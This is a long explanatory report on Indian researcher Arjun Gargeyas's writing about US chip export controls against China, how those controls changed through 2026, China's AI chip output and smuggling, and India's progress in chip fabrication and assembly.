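# Arjun Gargeyas on US Chip Export Controls Against China and Their Effects on India

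## Who is Arjun Gargeyas, and what has the United States restricted?

Arjun Gargeyas is an Indian technology-policy researcher who wrote in 2022 and 2023 about semiconductors, the diplomacy around them and American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions are export controls, rules that require a company to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022 BIS issued broad controls to limit China's access to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Two months later Gargeyas published his main text on the subject, written for Indian policymakers. Much of it concerns what India should do while larger powers compete over chips.

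Four undated profiles, all titled *Arjun Gargeyas*, outline his career. He earned a degree in electronics engineering in Bengaluru and worked at Nvidia, whose processors are the main target of the controls, and at the networking company Cisco. In 2021 and 2022 he was a research analyst on technology and geopolitics at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank in Bengaluru. He then held a University of Chicago fellowship that placed him, according to South Asian Voices, at India's Ministry of Electronics and IT. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, he worked there on the technology proposals for India's 2023 G20 presidency. He was a research assistant at the Belfer Center while studying for a master's degree in public policy. The latest position listed is a research fellowship at the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL) on data and AI in the clean energy transition. He was still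 a student when DIAL wrote its profile, and the profiles don't show what he does now.

Gargeyas began writing about chips at Takshashila. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kotasthane, Gargeyas and Prateek (2022), in *The Semiconductor Question in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, examined how the war might affect the chip industry, which buys neon and palladium from the two countries. Takshashila Institution's *Research*, an undated list of publications, also credits him with papers on chips in military technology, on trade policy for an Indian chip industry and on AI hardware in India. The text that deals directly with the October 2022 rules is *India in the Era of ‘Silicon Diplomacy’* (2022), a brief he wrote that December for the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. His 2023 article on a new technology partnership between India and the United States,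 South Asian Voices' *How the US-India iCET Can Drive New Age Technology Diplomacy*, mentions export controls in one sentence. That is his last known commentary on the controls, and no text by him on the revisions of October 2023 or later has surfaced.

### The supply chain

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, since nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. Many design companies, including Nvidia, own no factory and send their finished designs to a contract manufacturer. The manufacturer's factory, or fab, builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using machines that deposit material, print patterns with light and etch away unneeded material. Other plants then cut up the wafer, package the chips and check them, a stage called assembly and testing. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest processes and pack in the most transistors,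 while trailing-edge chips are made with older processes and go into cars, appliances and many other products.

Few countries hold more than one or two of these stages. In his 2022 brief, Gargeyas placed chip design and all EDA licences with American firms, wafers and light-sensitive chemicals with Japan, fabrication with Taiwan, and the key printing machines with the Dutch company ASML. This account is broadly right but imprecise in places. One of the three EDA firms he named, Mentor Graphics, had belonged to the German group Siemens since 2017. He also gave two figures for Taiwan's share of the world's chip manufacturing, over 60 per cent and over 50 per cent. The higher figure fits the market for contract manufacturing, which leaves out the chips that companies such as Intel and Samsung make for themselves.

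A government can block a stage of the chip supply chain when buyers have no substitute for what it controls. A Chinese company that wants a leading-edge AI chip (a processor, usually a GPU, suited to the large parallel calculations of AI) needs a design, the software to draw it, a fab able to print it and machines that only a handful of firms build. Losing any one of these stops production. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a 2020 study from a Georgetown University research centre, described the United States and a few democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs to them. It concluded that these countries could use export controls much as governments use them against weapons proliferation. China has been trying to end this dependence since at least 2014, when Beijing adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry at every stage of the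 chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Gargeyas pointed out that blocking chip sales to China would also hurt American firms, because China imported US$350 billion worth of chips in 2021, with the United States and South Korea as its biggest suppliers.

### The rules of October 2022

The United States had restricted individual Chinese companies before. Gargeyas wrote that in 2020 it ordered its firms to stop exporting chip technology to all Chinese chip companies, which overstates what happened. The measures of that year fell mainly on the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, through the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which a supplier may send controlled US items only under licence. What changed on 7 October 2022 was that BIS wrote rules for a whole country and a whole class of technology. Three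 weeks earlier, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recalls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had set the goal of "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

BIS required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached two thresholds. The first was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training a large model means linking thousands of processors. The second was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed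 a licence. Computers containing such chips needed one too. A separate provision covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, whatever chips it used.

A ban on buying chips would achieve little if China could make equivalents, and so the next part dealt with chipmaking tools. BIS added certain deposition machines to its control list. More importantly, it required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, down to spare parts, if the supplier knew that it was going to a Chinese fab producing advanced chips. "Advanced" had three meanings here:

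- processors and other logic chips made at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or beyond, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less
- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 layers or more

Fabs making older products could go on buying most American tools, unless the Entity List or some other rule stood in the way.

Because chipmaking machines need people to install and repair them, BIS also barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of chips at those advanced fabs without a licence, even where every item involved was foreign. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. An American engineer now needed a licence to service a Japanese machine in one of those Chinese fabs.

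The most far-reaching part was the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. A chip that a Taiwanese fab makes for a Chinese customer counts as an American export if the chip meets the thresholds and the fab relied on specified US software or equipment. BIS wrote one version of the rule for advanced chips, one for supercomputers and one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Practically every advanced fab uses American tools, so the rule covers almost all advanced chip production outside the United States. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, a legal survey of the rules, likewise says that all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and that China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality.

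Gargeyas had seen this mechanism used earlier in 2022, in the sanctions on Russia, and called it remarkable that they covered goods made in other countries with American technology. He described the October rules similarly, as applying to any company that uses American technology in its products. This description is slightly too broad, because the product must also meet the thresholds or be destined for a listed organisation or a covered supercomputer.

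The last element is the licensing policy, which determines how strict a licence requirement is in practice. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most Chinese applicants. It promised case-by-case review for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, and soon gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year authorisations to keep supplying their Chinese plants.

The rules were severe but limited. As Gargeyas wrote, they made it illegal to sell advanced computing chips to China without a licence. They did not cover most of the chips that China bought from American companies in 2022, which were for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Gargeyas overstated their reach in his introduction when he wrote that they "effectively stop all American chip technology from reaching China".

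### The changes since

Nvidia responded to the thresholds by selling China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. This put the chip below one of the two thresholds, so it needed no licence. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. A chip now needed a licence if its calculating power alone reached the same score of 4,800, and a further test of power per square millimetre caught smaller chips that a buyer might combine. ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo*, an opinion piece in a newsletter on Chinese technology, says this closed the main loopholes for GPUs. The update also added to the list of controlled tools and extended licence requirements to more countries. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored about 2,400 but had very fast memory.

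In the next round of controls, on 2 December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and revised the tool list again, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chipmaking tools built abroad, with an exemption for Japan and the Netherlands. The Asia Group, a consultancy, describes the exemption in its memorandum *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) as part of a bargain in which the two countries were to announce related controls of their own.

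The Biden administration's last large measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered countries besides China. It would have required licenses for AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

In 2025 the United States imposed and then withdrew restrictions on exports to China, mostly through letters to individual companies rather than published rules. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, which halted sales. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they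 needed licences to supply chip-design (EDA) software to China, and it lifted the requirement in early July, during trade talks with Beijing.

A larger loosening followed in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS kept the licence requirement for chips of that class but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 scores roughly 15,800 on the measure for which BIS had set a threshold of 4,800, so the change was substantial. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China, though it still took in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on Bloomberg.

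### The MATCH Act

Congress has meanwhile moved the other way. In April 2026, senators of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Faisal reports that it would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones, after which the United States would restrict the tools itself. The companies with most at stake are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Ma (2026) writes in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that the bill is expected to cover ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its most advanced ones. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the clause to require American permission instead. In effect, the act would put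 a deadline on the arrangement of December 2024, under which the Dutch and Japanese governments kept control of their own companies' exports.

As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act is still a bill. In July its backers moved to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill along with two other measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures, and the last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire reported his support on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress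 has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, which improves the measures' chances, but both chambers must still vote on the final text and the president must sign it.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill before then. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to a Reuters report cited in another *Global Times* article, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026). A week earlier, his trade minister had told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union.

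## Did Gargeyas expect the controls to hold China back, and have they?

Gargeyas made no firm prediction. In his December 2022 brief, he wrote that the new rules would keep China from developing or obtaining advanced computing hardware, and that they could damage China and other chipmakers economically. But he called their long-term effects unclear, because earlier sanctions had failed to stunt the growth of China's chip industry. He also thought no country could become self-sufficient in chips and none was likely to dominate the industry.

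### Growth under the earlier sanctions

He gave three pieces of evidence for that failure. Nineteen of the world's 20 fastest-growing chip firms were Chinese, a figure he took from a June 2022 Bloomberg report. The state's "Big Fund" for chips had raised 140 billion yuan (about US$22 billion) in its first round and roughly 200 billion yuan in a second in 2019. China had also become the largest importer of chipmaking equipment, with growth of 58 per cent in 2021.

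These figures measure the size of the industry and are weak evidence of how advanced it was. A small company can grow quickly by making simple chips, and the Big Fund's budget measures effort rather than results. The equipment figure even suggests weakness, since it shows how much Chinese fabs still relied on foreign machines. Equipment spending has stayed high since. According to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, it rose 35 per cent to $49.6 billion in 2024 and was $49.3 billion in 2025.

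Gargeyas's argument also depends on what the earlier sanctions were. The American measures of 2020 restricted a few Chinese companies, but he described them as an embargo on all Chinese chip firms. He wrote that Washington had told ASML to halt any exports to China, when ASML had lost only the sale of its most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, and went on selling older deep-ultraviolet machines. If both claims had been true, the boom of 2021 would be strong evidence that even a total embargo could not slow China down. His own 58 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with an embargo on the whole industry. The industry grew while only a few companies were restricted, which is weak evidence about the effect of rules that cover a whole country.

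His claim that the 2022 rules stop "all" American chip technology fails a similar check. The *2025 Factbook* (2025) from the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) values China's chip market in 2024 at $185.1 billion and puts American firms' share of every major regional market, including China's, at between 45 and 51 per cent. American firms therefore sold at least $83 billion of chips in China two years after the rules came in. Many of those chips then left China inside finished phones and computers. SIA does attribute the fall in shipments to China since 2022 partly to export controls.

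### From 4 to 17.4 per cent

Gargeyas's only numerical projection for China was of its share of world chip sales. He wrote that if China's industry kept growing at 30 per cent a year for three years, and other countries' growth rates stayed the same, its share would rise from "the current 4 percent" to 17.4 per cent, behind only the United States and South Korea. The arithmetic is wrong, because three years of 30 per cent growth would multiply China's sales by about 2.2 (1.3³), raising a 4 per cent share to at most about 8.8 per cent even if sales elsewhere didn't grow.

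He cited an SIA analysis that starts from a different share. SIA's *China's Share of Global Chip Sales Now Surpasses Taiwan's* (2022) put Chinese chip sales in 2020 at $39.8 billion, or 9 per cent of the world market, after growth of 30.6 per cent that year. It projected sales of $116 billion and a 17.4 per cent share by 2024. SIA wrote of three years of growth, but reaching $116 billion at 30.6 per cent a year takes the full four years from 2020 to 2024 (39.8 × 1.306⁴ ≈ 116). The projection also implies that chip sales from all other countries would grow by about 8 per cent a year.

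The source of the 4 per cent figure is unclear. SIA put China's share five years earlier at 3.8 per cent, and Gargeyas may have taken this for the current figure. Or he may have used a separate estimate of 4 per cent for 2021, which appears in Business Insider India's *US companies seize worldwide semiconductor trade* (2022).

China fell far short of the projected 17.4 per cent. SIA's factbook gives companies headquartered in China 4.5 per cent of the world market in 2024, the smallest share of the six economies it lists. That is about $28 billion, a quarter of the projected sum. The two SIA figures probably count different companies or products, so they don't show that China's share halved after 2020. If they were comparable, Chinese sales would have fallen by more than a quarter during a period of heavy investment.

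The projection was extrapolated from a record year, and its assumption about everyone else also proved wrong. Demand for AI raised world chip sales by almost 20 per cent in 2024, with memory sales up 79 per cent, and much of the money went to products that China struggles to make. American companies' share of world sales reached 53.4 per cent in 2025, the highest since 1984, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). But revenue shares partly reflect the prices Nvidia can charge, so they are a poor guide to the number or quality of chips China can make.

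### The Chip 4 and China's market

Gargeyas also doubted that China could be shut out, because America's partners earned too much there. In March 2022, Washington proposed a "Chip 4" alliance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. That August, in The Diplomat's *The Chip 4 Alliance Might Work on Paper, But Problems Will Persist*, he agreed that the four covered every major stage of the supply chain but expected China's market to divide them.

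South Korea was his main example. Mainland China and Hong Kong bought around 60 per cent of its chip exports, and China bought more than 48 per cent of its memory chip exports. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested billions of dollars in Chinese plants. Seoul also remembered that Beijing had retaliated against Korean businesses after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American anti-missile system. Gargeyas thought China could apply only limited pressure of this kind, because sanctions had left Chinese firms dependent on Samsung and SK Hynix for newer technology.

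One of his supporting claims looks wrong. He wrote that China accounted for 70 per cent of world demand for notebook computers and over 80 per cent of demand for mobile phones. Those are plausible shares of production, but Chinese consumers don't buy 80 per cent of the world's phones. This matters to his argument because chip sales to assembly plants can leave China if the plants move.

Washington needed these partners because American firms contribute 39 per cent of the chip supply chain's value and allied economies another 53 per cent, according to CSET. The allies restricted exports through their own national rules rather than through the Chip 4. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 update, describes how these rules fell short of the American ones. Japan required licences for 23 types of technology and the Netherlands for a small number of products. Neither named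 China as a country of concern or extended its controls to goods made abroad. Chinese chipmakers used the delay before the rules took effect to stock up on Dutch and Japanese machines.

Washington eased the conflict for South Korea by exempting Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. Beijing's best-known retaliation against a memory maker, in May 2023, targeted the American company Micron, which fits Gargeyas's view that China could not easily punish its Korean suppliers. He was right about the strain on the allies, and the Dutch government's protests against the MATCH Act show that it persists. But he underestimated how much the allies would restrict anyway, especially in chipmaking tools, where the restrictions only had to cover a few firms in two countries.

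### Why compute matters to the state

The controls target AI chips because governments now treat compute as a source of national power. Gargeyas made that argument about China in a South China Morning Post column, *How China’s national computing network will be a game changer*, written while he was at Takshashila. Takshashila Institution's *How China’s National Computing Network will be a Game Changer* calls the project he described "Eastern Data and Western Computing". The project links data centres in the rich east to new ones in the less developed west, and consists of eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres.

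He expected that with the network, data centres in the west could run on the region's renewable power, more industries could move their work online, and the armed forces would gain capacity for war simulations and cyber defence. He called computing power "a critical weapon in China's technological arsenal". South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network* quotes the country's data chief, Liu Liehong, similarly calling computing power a country's "core productive force". People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes the network.

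A network of this kind shares out processors but doesn't supply them, and Gargeyas does not discuss in the column where they would come from. His point about energy has become more important since. Martin, a business reporter at the German broadcaster DW, quotes an assessment that Chinese AI chips do less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, and that cheap power partly makes up for this.

### What China can make

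China's output of AI chips is growing fast from a low base, and most of it comes from Huawei. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its 2026 output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

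Two shortages resulting from the controls explain the gap. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times on older equipment. This is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per unit of area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030.

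The more urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Before the American restrictions of December 2024, Chinese firms built up a stock of more than ten million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year breaks down by type of memory:

| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
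| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion.

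This is the best evidence that the controls work, and an earlier analysis reached a similar result by a different method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed production figures for Huawei that it considered very generous, and still put Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later estimated the same number for that year, so Huawei did much better than most outsiders had expected, though largely with foreign parts.

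Nvidia sells to the whole world, so Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's does not measure China's compute as a share of America's. These comparisons also count only calculating speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's best chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some parts of running a finished model. In practice, Nvidia's better software widens the gap again. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

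### What China can get from abroad

Chinese companies use foreign chips as well as Chinese ones. They have bought many legally, including an estimated one million of Nvidia's H20 in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have also ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. On that rough calculation, the smuggled chips alone provide more compute than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

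A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), values the restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. There are no reliable statistics on smuggling, so this estimate could be far off, but the amount is too large to treat as minor leakage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws.

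A Chinese company that could not import a chip could more simply pay a data centre in another country to run its work on one. BIS targeted China's use of overseas data centres with a rule on 16 November 2026, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule restricts American exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes. It also reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into diversion to China.

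It is too early to see what effect the rule has. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes two directions Washington could take, strict enforcement or bargaining with Beijing, and considers a path between them more likely than either.

Foreign chips help explain why Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, puts the American lead in models at three to six months and suggests that it may stretch to nine. He attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His numbers are loose, but Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and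 limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The small gap therefore doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because Chinese developers kept up partly by using American compute.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Many critics of the controls accept that China is short of chips today, but argue that the shortage helps Huawei over time. By keeping Nvidia's best products out, they say, Washington gave Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. (This can only mean the market for restricted AI chips, since Nvidia still earns billions of dollars a quarter in China from lesser ones.) It also reports that SMIC plans to raise production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis'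 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts a lower figure, 80,000 in 2027, but also projects that SMIC will have enough capacity for millions of Ascend processors.

Software may matter even more in the long run. Nvidia's software is good partly because the world's leading AI companies use it and report its faults. Epoch AI, whose figures otherwise favour the controls, describes how the same process could begin at Huawei. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and each problem they find helps Huawei improve the next version. For now, they still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

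Gargeyas's former institute, Takshashila, has since developed his doubts into a general theory. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) compares the chip controls with earlier attempts to deny countries nuclear, space and computing technology. He concludes that denial works only when several countries jointly control the supply, the target cannot easily build its own version, and no other partner will help. He thinks the American controls meet the first condition well, but that China has the research base, money and home market to adapt. He predicts that the controls will bring the United States large gains for three to five years. By 2030, he expects Chinese technology to be inferior to the West's but adequate for most civilian and military uses, and within a decade, he expects China to be an increasingly independent rival in a divided world market.

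Gargeyas compares China to India, which built its own rockets and nuclear industry after other countries refused to supply it. The comparison is imperfect because the value of an AI chip depends on what chips competitors have, whereas a rocket that reaches orbit is useful whatever other countries launch. Nvidia's chips keep improving, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times within a year.

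It is also hard to tell how much of China's effort the controls caused. The Big Fund dates from 2014, eight years before the October rules, and Beijing would have gone on subsidising chips without the controls. But they probably changed the behaviour of private buyers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could order from Nvidia.

Goswami's and Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030 are closer than they look, because China could have enough compute for most of its needs and still be far behind in training the largest models. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026.

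## What openings did he see for India in the chip industry, and have they materialised?

Gargeyas wanted India to work through alliances, specialise in one part of the chip supply chain and become "indispensable" there, because no country can make everything a chip needs. In his 2022 brief, he argued that a government that subsidises its own firms to become self-sufficient will fail and miss the chance to build a more reliable supply chain with partners.

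He called India "a novice" with a "negligible" share of the market. In 2022 the country had no large commercial fab, and its strengths were its chip designers and low-cost labour for assembly and testing. Earlier that year, he and his colleague Pranay Kotasthane wrote in the Takshashila Institution's *Complement to Succeed* that seven of the ten largest chip companies without their own fabs had design offices in India.

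Neither strength makes India as hard to replace as ASML. Malaysia and Vietnam also offer cheap assembly labour. Chip designers are scarcer, and India has about a fifth of the world's. But Bhandari (2025) notes in *India's Semiconductor Mission* that they often work to the specifications of foreign multinationals. Indian companies own little of the resulting intellectual property.

The Indian government has not specialised much either. In December 2021 it launched a programme of 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion) for fabs, display plants, packaging and design, run by a new agency, the India Semiconductor Mission. In July 2026 it approved a second phase of 1.275 trillion rupees (about $13 billion), which adds chipmaking machines, materials and research. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, the official announcement, describes the approach as "building the complete ecosystem". Bhandari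 sees a more modest goal of building enough capacity at each stage to withstand disruption. In practice the spending has favoured assembly. Nine of the 12 plants approved so far package chips, and only one is a silicon fab.

### The Quad fund and Pax Silica

His first proposal was a Quad Semiconductor Resilience Fund, shared by India, the United States, Japan and Australia. The four had announced a joint chip initiative in September 2021 to map capacity and find weak points, but Gargeyas saw "negligible movement" on it a year later. The fund would have paid for a fab in each country, serving a growing field such as AI or electric vehicles and using a process suited to that country's money and skills. It would also have paid for a research centre in each country's strongest area, which for India was chip design, and covered import duties on chipmaking machines and licence fees for EDA software.

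He didn't say how large the fund should be, who would pay into it or who would choose the projects. An earlier proposal from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2021) was more specific. It called for a Quad consortium to manage the money and build fabs for analog and memory chips at 45 nanometres and above in India, Japan or Australia, while the United States concentrated on the most advanced chips.

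The part about import duties makes little sense, because the members charge those duties themselves. If the fund paid India's duty on a Japanese machine, its money would pass to the Indian treasury. India could waive the duty instead. Gargeyas and Kotasthane had recommended lower tariffs in their article on Taiwan.

The Quad has not created such a fund. At their September 2024 summit, its leaders welcomed a memorandum on handling disruptions to chip supply, which continued the mapping work of 2021 and financed no fabs. At the same summit, India and the United States announced a fab for defence chips, according to The Diplomat's *The Strategic Significance of India’s First National Security Semiconductor Plant* (2024). Singh's *“Shakti” semiconductor plant a key (first) step for US-India cooperation* identifies the partners as two Indian companies, Bharat Semi and 3rdiTech, and the US Space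 Force. The deal involves only two of the Quad's four members, and the fab is not among the 12 plants approved under India's own programme.

The American-led Pax Silica coalition has since taken over much of what Gargeyas wanted from the Quad. Washington launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Japan and Australia joined at the start and India in February 2026, so all four Quad countries now belong. The State Department wants Congress to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, according to Manoj (2026) in *US Announces $250 Million Funding for Pax Silica Initiative*. The Mainstream's *India explores access to $250 million Pax Silica fund to strengthen semiconductor* reports that India is interested in using it. The whole sum would cover about 2 per cent of the cost of the one silicon fab now under construction in India.

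### A fab with Taiwan

Gargeyas also suggested that India persuade Taiwan to build a "low-investment trailing edge fab" in the country. He and Kotasthane reasoned in their article that the United States, Europe and Japan were already courting Taiwanese companies for leading-edge fabs, and that India could avoid competing with them by making analog chips on older processes, such as 65 nanometres. Analog chips handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, and many gain little from smaller transistors. The two also argued that a failure would cost less.

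Of his proposals, this came closest to happening. In February 2024, India approved a fab at Dholera, in Gujarat, which Tata Electronics would build with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip. Inc42's *Tata’s Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India’s First Chip* reported a budget of up to 910 billion rupees (about $11 billion) and a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, and said Powerchip's chairman had promised 28-nanometre chips by the end of 2026.

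Commercial production at Tata's plant should now begin in mid-2028, later than planned, and mainly at 90 nanometres instead of 28, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). Tata replied that it had always planned to start with 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later. That is hard to reconcile with its parent company's annual report, in which the chairman wrote that the group had chosen to begin with 28. 凤凰网's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), a Chinese article on the same Bloomberg story, quotes his statement. In September India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, again gave 2028 as the likely date for the first wafer, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

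The downgrade to 55 and 90 nanometres brings the fab closer to the 65 that Gargeyas and Kotasthane had recommended. But $11 billion is not a low investment, and most of it is public money. The central government pays half the cost of an approved project. Gujarat adds 40 per cent of that amount, or another 20 per cent of the cost, which brings the public share to the 70 per cent that Clarke reports in *Tata’s Indian fab to produce silicon in 2026, say reports*. On the original budget, taxpayers would pay about $7.7 billion and Tata $3.3 billion.

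### Assembly and design

Gargeyas expected Taiwanese companies to move assembly and design work to India as well. Assembly needs less capital than a fab and employs many workers with modest skills. In the brief he named Foxconn and Wistron as the companies to attract, but they mainly put together phones and computers. The earlier article named better candidates, ASE and Powertech, which package and test chips.

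Assembly has become the most successful part of India's programme, though mostly without Taiwan. The American memory maker Micron opened a $2.75 billion plant at Sanand, in Gujarat, on 28 February 2026. The Indian company Kaynes opened a plant on 31 March that cost $394 million, took 14 months to build and can produce 6.3 million components a day, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026). In July CG Semi opened an $870 million plant that will package 200 million chips a year at first, according to *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026). CG Semi's partners are Renesas of Japan and Stars Microelectronics of Thailand. Two smaller plants, owned by CDIL and Suchi Semicon, began commercial production on 17 September, according to *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026).

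That makes five of the 12 approved plants, all for assembly and testing. For now, the chips that Indian politicians describe as made in India are only packaged there.

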